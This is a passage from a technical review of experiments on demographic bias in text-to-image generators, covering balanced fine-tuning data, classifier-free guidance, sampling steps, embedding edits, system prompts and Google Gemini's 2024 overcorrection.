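The reverse experiment keeps the encoder's design and changes the pairs it learns from. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) did this for CLIP-type models, using an algorithm that adjusts the data to reduce uneven representation and stereotyped associations.

Fine-tuning on the balanced data worked well against uneven representation but less well against biased associations. Balancing tended to help the models classify pictures but could make them worse at matching pictures with captions. Better data and newer designs seemed to reduce this problem. With quality filters and a newer model, SigLIP, balancing raised the rate of finding a correct caption among the top five results from 86% to 87%.

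The weaker result for associations matters more for a generator's text encoder, because the link between "nurse" and women is an association. Even removing such associations completely wouldn't by itself balance the pictures, as the theory of the denoising loss shows. The experiment didn't include a generator, so it can't show how much the pictures would change.

### Fine-tuning a generator on balanced pictures

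In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at the company Runway (2023) changed the pairs but not the generator's design. They combined 170 professions with 57 ethnicities, three age groups, and different genders, clothes and places. The language model GPT-3.5 turned the combinations into about 89,000 detailed prompts, and Stable Diffusion XL generated one picture for each. The prompts specified men and women about equally often, and 596 specified a non-binary person.

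They then fine-tuned two versions of each model, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, on these pictures, one with captions that named each person's gender and ethnicity and one with captions that left both out. They tested each version by generating ten pictures for each of 340 prompts that specified neither gender nor ethnicity. An AI model, BLIP-2, labelled the people, and its gender labels matched the researchers' own on 99.9% of 750 pictures.

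Their measure, disparate impact, is the share of pictures showing women divided by the share showing men. An even split gives a ratio of 1, and a common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias against women.

| Generator | Before fine-tuning | Captions name gender and ethnicity | Captions leave them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.45 (31% women) | 0.89 (47% women) | 1.57 (61% women) |
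| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.46 (32% women) | 0.45 (31% women) | 0.61 (38% women) |

The ratio can make changes look larger than they are. Esposito and colleagues describe the move from 0.45 to 0.89 as a 97.7% improvement, while the share of women rose by 16 percentage points. The rule also tests only for too few women, so a ratio of 1.57 passes even though dividing men by women gives 0.64, which fails. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, naming gender in the captions therefore gave the more balanced result, and leaving it out produced a new skew towards women.

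For Stable Diffusion XL, leaving gender out of the captions gave the more balanced result. But in both models, omitting gender did more to raise the share of women. In version 1.5, the share rose by 30 points when the captions omitted gender and by 16 when they named it. In XL, it rose by 6 points when they omitted gender and fell by 1 when they named it. This fits the theory of the denoising loss, since training on captions that name gender needn't change what the network draws when a prompt names only the occupation.

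The theory doesn't explain why version 1.5 reached 61% women. The training pictures were balanced, so a perfect fit to captions without gender words would give about 50%. It also doesn't explain why naming gender raised the share of women by 16 points in version 1.5 but had almost no effect in XL. One possible reason is that XL had drawn the training pictures itself. When the captions kept the gender words, they matched pictures roughly like those XL already drew for such descriptions, so training had little to correct. Esposito and colleagues leave the difference between the models for future research.

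#### Changing the mix of skin tones

Another of their experiments comes closer to a controlled test of the data. They fine-tuned separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on pictures of people with one perceived skin tone, and another copy on an even mix of skin tones. None of the captions named ethnicity or gender.

| Fine-tuning pictures | Light skin in output | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
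| None | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| 11,900 light | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| 11,900 medium | 66% | 32% | 1% |
| 11,900 dark | 13% | 6% | 81% |
| 35,600 evenly mixed | 39% | 26% | 34% |

The copies trained only on light skin and only on dark skin started from the same generator and used the same number of training pictures, but people with dark skin made up 6% of those generated by the light-skin copy and 81% of those generated by the dark-skin copy. This is strong evidence that the pictures paired with a prompt's words can determine who appears. The copy trained only on medium skin tones still produced mostly light skin, so the skin tones in the output don't simply match those in the new data.

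The exact percentages are less reliable because BLIP-2, which both sorted the training pictures and labelled the output, matched the researchers' skin-tone labels only 63.4% of the time. If it labels many medium tones as light, that could partly explain the odd result for medium skin. The even mix also had three times as many pictures as the other sets, so its success may be partly due to its size.

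Fine-tuning didn't noticeably reduce the pictures' quality. In 64.1% of side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the faces from the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained without gender and ethnicity words. A stronger generator had produced its training pictures, so some of this improvement may be unrelated to diversity.

#### Balanced head counts and varied faces

A dataset can contain equal numbers from every group and still show very similar people within each. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SynthFaces* with 1,000 faces made by a fast version of the generator Flux.2. They measured imbalance in perceived age, race and gender as the divergence from equal shares, where 0 means equal. Prompts that cycled through the groups reduced the imbalance from 0.891 to 0.101. But the faces also became more alike: the average distance between each face and the one most similar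 to it, measured with face-recognition embeddings, fell from 0.257 to 0.201. Esposito and colleagues' training pictures also came from prompts of this kind and may have had the same problem.

Karpukhin and colleagues instead trained a small model to produce face embeddings for a chosen age, race and gender, and used other generators to turn the embeddings into pictures. This gave an imbalance of 0.037 and an average distance of 0.751. The finished dataset contains 150,000 captioned pictures of about 15,000 invented people. Removing flawed and overly similar faces raised the imbalance in age from almost zero to 0.121, so filtering can skew even a dataset designed for balance.

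The captions leave out the attributes that the researchers balanced, as did the captions in one of Runway's versions. A generator trained on them might learn to show those attributes more evenly when a prompt doesn't specify them. But the researchers fine-tuned a system that places a given person in new scenes, and they tested whether it preserved faces equally well across groups. They didn't count who appears when a prompt doesn't specify the person.

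### Training without text

Zhang and colleagues' generators, described in the previous section, use no text encoder, captions or guidance setting. They shifted the shares of clear-cut attributes, such as perceived gender, by less than one percentage point on average, but shifted the shares of attributes that are a matter of degree by several points.

Zhang and colleagues drew random samples of 10,000 real pictures and found that they differed from the full set of held-back pictures much less than the generated pictures did, so chance doesn't account for the shifts. They also trained on the celebrity photographs three times with different random starts, and the runs mostly ended at the same shares.

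Models that made good pictures could still get the proportions wrong. A smaller diffusion model made only slightly worse pictures than the large one but shifted the proportions much more. BigGAN, an older type of generator trained to make pictures that a second network classifies as real, also had much bigger shifts than the large diffusion model, although their overall quality scores were similar.

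Earlier experiments found more drift. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) trained diffusion models on balanced sets of faces, and their output strayed from an even split by an amount that varied with the dataset and its size. In *Gaussian Harmony* (2023), a diffusion model trained on a gender-balanced set of faces drew more men than women. When trained on the complete dataset, it also drew a larger share of white-looking people and a smaller share of people over 40 than were in the training pictures.

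The results also disagree about older generators. The 2023 paper on diffusion-based faces found much less bias in models of BigGAN's type than in diffusion models, while Zhang and colleagues found more in BigGAN. Model size, the amount of data and the choice of classifier could all contribute to these disagreements. The experiments suggest that a large, well-trained diffusion model can reproduce the proportions in its data closely, but a small one may not. This is another reason to be cautious about Kuchlous and colleagues' 64-pixel generator, whose skew may partly come from poor training. *How I Met Your Bias* also trained small generators on deliberately skewed data, but used them to study sampling settings.

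### Generated pictures as training data

People post generated pictures online, where developers may collect them to train the next model. If every generator slightly exaggerated the skews in its data, those skews could grow with each round of training.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, simulated one round of this process. They took about 2.8 million pairs from Google's Conceptual Captions and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a new picture for each caption. They then replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the original pictures and trained a CLIP-type model three times on each mixture. They did the same for two captioning models, using the smaller MS-COCO dataset.

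Bias didn't grow consistently as the share of generated pictures rose. The CLIP-type model's accuracy in finding the right picture for a caption became more equal between men and women but less equal between age groups, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. On another measure, which compares how tightly the model clusters each group's pictures, the gap between age groups narrowed. Half of the comparisons showed no clear trend. One captioning model's descriptions became more closely tied to skin tone, with its bias score rising from 1.1 to 3.1. The other captioning model's score was 2.2 both with no generated pictures and with only generated pictures.

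Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original pictures were already skewed, with about ten lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one in one part of the data, so replacing them with similarly skewed pictures might change little. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces in group scenes, which made it harder for the new models to learn from gender or age. Newer generators draw faces better, so any protection the blurring gave may be gone.

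The choice of prompts may be a more important reason. Chen and colleagues used captions from the dataset as prompts, assuming that people write similar ones. Seshadri and colleagues had found that Stable Diffusion closely reproduces the gender balance of its training pictures when prompted with training captions, but departs from it much more when given short prompts. If most generated pictures posted online come from short prompts, Chen and colleagues' simulation would underestimate the feedback. Their dataset was also less than a hundredth the size of CLIP's, and they didn't train a new image generator, so the experiment doesn't show whom such a generator would draw.

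*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024), a later test, repeatedly added generated pictures to the training data of image classifiers. It also found that whether bias grew depended on the details, including the dataset, the classifier's design and the quality of the generator. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that repeatedly training language models on generated text widened differences between demographic groups well before the usual measures of quality got worse.

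In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) retrained chest X-ray image generators on their own output. Each generation learned only from the previous generation's pictures. Men made up 53% of the patients in the real X-rays and 70% in the fourth generation's pictures. The range of ages also narrowed.

Mixing real X-rays back in had uneven effects. With half real data, 52.6% of the fourth generation's patients were male, close to the original share. The shift in age was 10.3 years with no real data, 10.5 with a quarter, 8.6 with half and 7.6 with three quarters. Generating more pictures didn't help, as men reached 74.2% whether the number of pictures stayed fixed or grew fivefold. The fixed-size run seems to repeat the original all-synthetic procedure, which ended at 69.5%, so results may vary by several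 points from run to run. The apparent advantage of a half-and-half mix is therefore uncertain, but variation of that size can't explain the whole rise from 53%.

An X-ray generator trained only on its own output is an extreme case, because web collections still contain many real photographs, and developers filter the collections and write new captions. The experiment shows that a small imbalance can grow over repeated rounds of training, but not how quickly one would grow in a general text-to-image generator's pictures of nurses and engineers.

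## Experiments on a finished generator: guidance, sampling, prompts and internal associations

The experiments in the previous section changed what a generator learned. A generator's pictures can also change while its weights stay the same, because the weights determine only the noise estimate at each step. Other software controls how strongly each step follows the prompt, how many steps there are and what text the generator receives.

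### The guidance formula

Most text-to-image diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures match the prompt better but reduces their variety. During training, the software sometimes replaces a caption with an empty one (∅), so the denoising network also learns to estimate noise without a caption. When the generator draws a picture, the network makes both estimates at every step, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

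guided estimate = f(xₜ, t, y) + w · [ f(xₜ, t, y) − f(xₜ, t, ∅) ]

*How I Met Your Bias* writes the formula this way, with w = 0 for no guidance. Many programs and papers instead report w + 1 as the guidance scale, so a scale of 1 means no guidance, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's default of 7.5 means w = 6.5. From here on, "scale" means w + 1.

Dividing a noise estimate by −σ gives a score, so guidance combines scores in the same way. In the ideal case, the generator would draw picture x for caption y with a probability proportional to

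p(x | y) · ( p(x | y) / p(x) )^w

Without guidance, only the first factor remains, and the process depends only on how often each kind of picture accompanies the caption. Guidance adds the second factor, which contains a measure of association between picture and caption. An ideal CLIP model learns the logarithm of this same ratio.

### Departures from the base rate

The table shows two cases with w = 1. The base rate is a group's share of all the people in the data, whatever the caption.

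| Case | Group | Share for the word | Base rate | Share × (share / base rate) | Guided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Women | 90% | 50% | 1.62 | 99% |
| A | Men | 10% | 50% | 0.02 | 1% |
| B | Men | 55% | 65% | 0.47 | 45% |
| B | Women | 45% | 35% | 0.58 | 55% |

In case A, guidance nearly eliminates men. In case B, most of the people pictured with the word are men, but the share of men is lower than in the data as a whole. Guidance exaggerates that difference and turns the male majority into a minority. With w = 2, the share of men would fall further, to 35%. Because guidance exaggerates differences from the data as a whole, it can reduce a group's share even when that group is the majority in the pictures paired with the word.

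In the invented nurse collection, 80% of the pictures show blue scrubs and 70% show a hospital. By the same calculation, an ideal generator guided with w = 1 would show blue scrubs in 99.9% of its nurse pictures and a hospital in 99.3%, because both are rare outside that collection.

These calculations treat each attribute as if it were the only thing in the picture. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a fuller version, in which a group's share depends on how strongly its pictures match the prompt. They prove that if match strength has the same distribution in every group, ideal guidance leaves the groups' shares unchanged at every scale. Guidance would therefore favour women for "nurse" only if the network treated pictures of female nurses as better matches.

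Real sampling only approximates the formula. The software applies guidance separately at each noise level, and the combined steps don't generally produce a sample from the ideal guided distribution. At the default scale of 7.5, the formula for case A would give about 14 million women for every man, but measured shifts are much smaller.

### Guidance in small models

Kim and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits. The share of red digits rose in equal steps from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, so red and green were equally common overall. Without guidance, the model's colour shares were about two percentage points from those in the data. Guidance widened the gap, and about two thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest guidance scales. The dividing line between digits that became redder and those that became greener was at 45% red, fairly close to the overall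 share of 50%.

They also tried an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier pushes the picture towards the requested digit. They trained one classifier on the original digits and another on digits with the colour shares reversed. The same diffusion model exaggerated the colours in opposite directions depending on which classifier guided it, so the guidance must have caused the difference.

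*How I Met Your Bias* contains an even clearer example of a common feature disappearing from the generated pictures. In one of its datasets, each of the ten digits usually had its own background colour. Most nines were on grey, which is also roughly the average of the ten colours. With strong guidance (w = 12), the model stopped drawing nines on grey, because guidance pushed the pictures away from the average colour.

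For a fairer test, the researchers used only two digits, whose colours were red and green. In the models' images, digits had their usual colours less often than in the data when guidance was weak and there were few diffusion steps, but more often when guidance was strong. The same trained model could therefore reduce or amplify a skew, depending on these settings.

A model trained on faces, where most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men, also produced more skewed images as guidance increased. The paper gives the share of training faces that fit this pattern as 95% in its text and 99.5% in some of its captions. The skew rose with guidance whichever figure is right, but the figure affects the guidance level at which the model went from reducing the bias in its training data to amplifying it.

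### Guidance in text-to-image generators

Kim and colleagues tested how strongly guidance affects pictures of workers by prompting Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and a version of FLUX.2 for 33 occupations at five guidance scales each. In FLUX.2, the share of women in pictures of an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between scales. An audit at a single scale would miss this variation.

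The researchers then compared the lowest and highest guidance scales for 25 occupations with published workforce figures, using four wordings for each. The line between prompts that gained women and prompts that lost them was at 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2, whereas it would be at 50% if guidance simply exaggerated majorities. With a base rate of 63% women, ideal guidance at w = 1 would lower an occupation's share of women from 55% to 47%.

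This helps explain Girrbach and colleagues' finding that newer generators exaggerate male majorities more often than female ones. In FLUX.2, raising the scale increased the share of men in 96% of the prompts for mostly male occupations, but increased the share of women in only 40% of the prompts for mostly female occupations. The difference was much smaller in Stable Diffusion 3, at 75% and 71%.

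Kim and colleagues inferred the base rates from these curves rather than counting people in the training data, which the developers haven't published. But they also tested the explanation directly by shifting the embedding of the empty prompt towards "male". The dividing lines moved to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2, and the asymmetry shrank. This is good evidence that the estimate without a caption influences who appears. It doesn't show why that estimate favours women. The developers may have rebalanced their data or training loss. If so, an effort to include more women made many occupations look more male at the guidance scales people use.

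The dividing line could also explain why wording has a large effect. Two neutral prompts for the same occupation can start on opposite sides of the line, and guidance then pushes them further apart.

The pattern for race was less regular. In Stable Diffusion 3, guidance sometimes increased the majority group's share and sometimes reduced it. In pictures of photographers, it increased the shares of two groups at once.

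Guidance can also undo attempts to balance a generator. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been balanced at a guidance scale of 7.5, one by fine-tuning and one by editing some of its weights. Across scales from 2.5 to 12.5, the share of women in pictures of an occupation varied by an average of 19.3 points in the fine-tuned version and 13.2 in the edited one. Adjusting the empty prompt separately for each occupation reduced these ranges to 9.4 and 7.6 points.

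Rahman and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 at different guidance scales with three prompts. The prompt for a lawyer consistently produced masculine-looking pictures, and the prompt for a friendly librarian in a cosy library consistently produced feminine-looking ones. Pictures for the third prompt, a lead scientist in a lab coat and goggles, stayed close to an even mix of the two, so changing the scale doesn't make the pictures for every prompt strongly masculine or feminine.

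To save computation, the researchers based the formal verdicts on a small network trained to predict how CLIP's gender score would develop during generation, which was 19 times faster than generating and scoring the pictures themselves. They concluded that the lawyer and librarian prompts exceeded the allowed gap of 0.10 from an even gender balance, and that the scientist prompt was inconclusive. The first two results are far enough above the limit to be convincing. For the scientist prompt, the network's predictions differed from the actual scores by as much as 0.093, nearly as much as the allowed gap, and the reported uncertainty doesn't include this error.

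### Steps, fresh noise and faster models

The number of denoising steps also affects the gender balance of the pictures. *How I Met Your Bias* used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate portraits of lawyers with between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. The difference is only 3.8 percentage points, but it cut the share of women from 5.1% to 1.3%. Each setting had at least 673 usable pictures, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

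With more sampling steps, the share of men kept rising even after scores for picture quality levelled off. The researchers kept only pictures with one clearly visible face, so the results could also reflect differences in which pictures passed this check.

Some samplers add fresh random noise between denoising steps. The researchers had expected this to produce more rare combinations, but in the digit models it made the colours more skewed. They suggest that fresh noise can move a picture off its path, usually onto one that leads to the majority, because there are more of those paths. The number of steps mattered in these small models only when the sampler added fresh noise, but it mattered in Stable Diffusion even without fresh noise, so this explanation can't cover every case.

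Companies also replace slow generators with faster versions trained to need only a few steps. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 such models with their slower counterparts. They prompted for 48 kinds of object, such as cars, and labelled the object's colour when the prompt did not specify it. After a correction for chance, the difference in colour distributions ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. A difference of 0.303 means that about 30% of the pictures would need a different colour to match the slower model's distribution.

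The direction of the change depended on the method. Two fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL produced fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones, while a fast version of FLUX did the opposite. Naming the colour in the prompt removed 74% to 90% of the difference in the five models tested. In a smaller comparison of perceived gender, one fast model slightly exaggerated the original's skew and two others barely changed it. Extra training had altered the fast models' weights, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using fewer steps. But they show that a generator's defaults can change without a new collection of captioned photographs.

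### When the person's gender becomes fixed

If the gender of the person in a picture is settled early in generation, changing the prompt halfway through may not change it. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by starting with one gender word and switching to the other. In some cases, only half of the finished pictures showed the second gender. The picture's layout was largely fixed in the first 10% to 20% of steps. PixArt-Σ was an exception to the general pattern.

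They used this result to reduce the difference in how generators depict men and women at work. For the first few steps, their method averages the noise estimates for "man" and "woman", which favours layouts that suit both. It then uses only the estimate for the gender the user asked for. Across four generators, the method removed 79% to 97% of the average gap in features such as pose and activity, while at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender. The weights stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the early steps contribute to the difference between the man at work and the woman posing.

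*LightFair* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the generator draws the main subject first and adds attributes such as gender afterwards. As a picture of a doctor emerged from noise in its experiment, gender was almost impossible to see with 70% of the noise schedule remaining. Hair and facial features appeared later.

These findings can both be right, because an attribute can be fixed before it becomes visible. In the one-number example of a nurse picture, if the sampler added no fresh noise, the starting noise alone determined whether the run would end with a woman or a man, before any face was visible. The experiments with coloured digits suggest that the decisive period begins after the very first steps. Adding fresh noise at intermediate noise levels changed the colour shares, but adding it at the highest and lowest levels barely changed them.

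*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) also argues that demographic attributes are largely settled early, but one of its tests shows that later steps can still change who appears. The method adjusts the prompt's embedding while Stable Diffusion 2.1 is generating an image. A single early adjustment hardly changed the gender imbalance, which went from 0.82 to 0.81 on a scale where lower means more even. Repeated adjustments reduced it to 0.29, and combining the two reduced it to 0.25. The early adjustment may have been too weak to have much effect.

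*OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) proposes a way to measure how an attribute such as gender develops at each step of generation. The software takes the half-finished picture and calculates how the generator would change it for the prompts "a man" and "a woman". The difference between these changes gives a direction for gender. The software then measures how closely the generator's actual change for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", matches that direction. This could identify the steps that add a stereotype before a face is visible. It wouldn't show whether the generator learned the stereotype from its image-text pairs or from later tuning.

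### Editing associations inside the model

Researchers can also change a generator's internal numbers and see whether the person it draws by default changes. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, did this with FLUX.1-dev without altering any weights. For each of ten occupations, they calculated how the CLIP embedding changed when they added "female" to the prompt. They averaged these changes to get a direction for "female" and found one for "male" in the same way.

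They then added these directions to the embeddings of occupations they had not used to calculate the directions. Carpenters, who looked male by default, began to look female at a strength of about 0.75, and nurses began to look male at about 1.5. The pictures remained recognisable as carpenters and nurses throughout these changes, and deteriorated sharply only at strengths above 3.

Although FLUX.1-dev has two text encoders, changing the CLIP embedding alone was enough to reverse the gender. The directions for "male" and "female" pointed partly the same way instead of being exact opposites, perhaps because both words make the prompt more clearly about a person. An edit meant to change only gender may therefore also change other things.

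Another method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), changes the weights that cross-attention layers use to process the prompt. It generates test pictures for an occupation, measures their gender balance, and adjusts the weights to bring that balance closer to the target. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still 18.0 percentage points from an even split on average after this edit, compared with 14.1 points for a version with a fine-tuned text encoder.

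The 2026 paper on CLIP-guided denoising compared several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using six professions.

| Method | What it changes | Gender imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.85 |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights | 0.90 |
| DebiasVL | Prompt embeddings, by a fixed rule | 0.43 |
| *LightFair* | Text encoder | 0.33 |
| CLIP-guided denoising | Prompt embedding, repeatedly during generation | 0.26 |

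UCE did not reduce gender imbalance here, although it reduced racial imbalance from 0.63 to 0.50. Its success seems to depend on the generator, the occupations and the details of the edit. CLIP-guided denoising has a low imbalance score partly because it sets a target gender for each picture so that the total comes out even.

A successful edit shows one place where people can control an association, but the association may have formed elsewhere. Suppose a text encoder gave "nurse" a neutral embedding, but the denoising network had learned to draw nurses as women because most nurses in the training pairs were female. Adding the direction for "male" to the embedding would still produce men, even though the encoder had not caused the skew. Conversely, an edit to the cross-attention weights could compensate for a biased encoder.

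Edits to different parts of a generator can therefore change the same default. The strength of the push needed to reverse a default also doesn't show where the default came from. Reversing the default for nurses took about twice as strong a push as for carpenters, but the difference could come from the embedding, the denoising network's response to it, or both. The small experiment with biased word embeddings and balanced pictures came closer to separating these causes, because the researchers controlled what each part had learned from.

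### System prompts and rewritten prompts

Many newer generators process prompts with a language model, which may also receive a system prompt. This is a standing instruction that the user doesn't see, for example to describe the requested picture in detail. Park, An and colleagues (2025) examined whether such instructions affect who appears in the generated pictures in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*.

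They first compared four generators that use language models, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use older text encoders. Each generator drew ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts, and an AI model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. On average, the generators with language models were further from equal shares, but they followed the prompts more closely. This comparison can't isolate the language model's effect, because the two groups also differ in their training data and image networks.

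Removing the system prompt from the same generator is a better test. When Park and colleagues did this, the embeddings of neutral occupations became less strongly associated with gender. They also had the language model turn its internal representation of each prompt back into words. The resulting text often contained gendered words that the user had not written when the system prompt was present, and such words were much rarer without it.

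The connection with the finished pictures is less certain. The demographic attributes in the decoded text matched those in the pictures only 64% of the time, and two skewed sets of labels can agree fairly often by chance. Removing the system prompt increased the variety of the pictures only slightly on average, and for Qwen-Image it made no clear difference with longer prompts.

Park and colleagues then replaced the standard instruction with one written for each prompt. The language model first identified likely stereotypes, then wrote an instruction for itself to vary whatever the user had left open. A request for "a male art teacher" would still produce men, but their age and ethnicity could vary. This made the pictures more balanced in the generators tested, and Qwen-Image's prompt-following score barely changed, from 0.877 to 0.874. The image network's weights stayed the same, so wording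 alone can shift the demographic balance.

A more detailed prompt doesn't necessarily produce more varied pictures. Scores for demographic skew rose when the researchers added an attribute or an activity to the prompt, and rose again when a language model expanded it into a long description. The scores excluded any attribute that the prompt stated, so the increase came from the other attributes. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. A long description may also make the ten pictures generated from it more alike because it describes one scene.

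The best-known example of a correction that went too far is Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users posted pictures from the chatbot that showed Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War, and other historical figures with implausible ethnicities. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. It said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

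Google did not say whether this tuning consisted of hidden instructions, changes to the model's weights or both, so it is unclear which part of the system caused the pictures. The training photographs are an unlikely cause, since photographs of German soldiers from that war overwhelmingly show white men. By contrast, a later Gemini model that Balestri audited in January 2026 generated almost only white-looking people by default.
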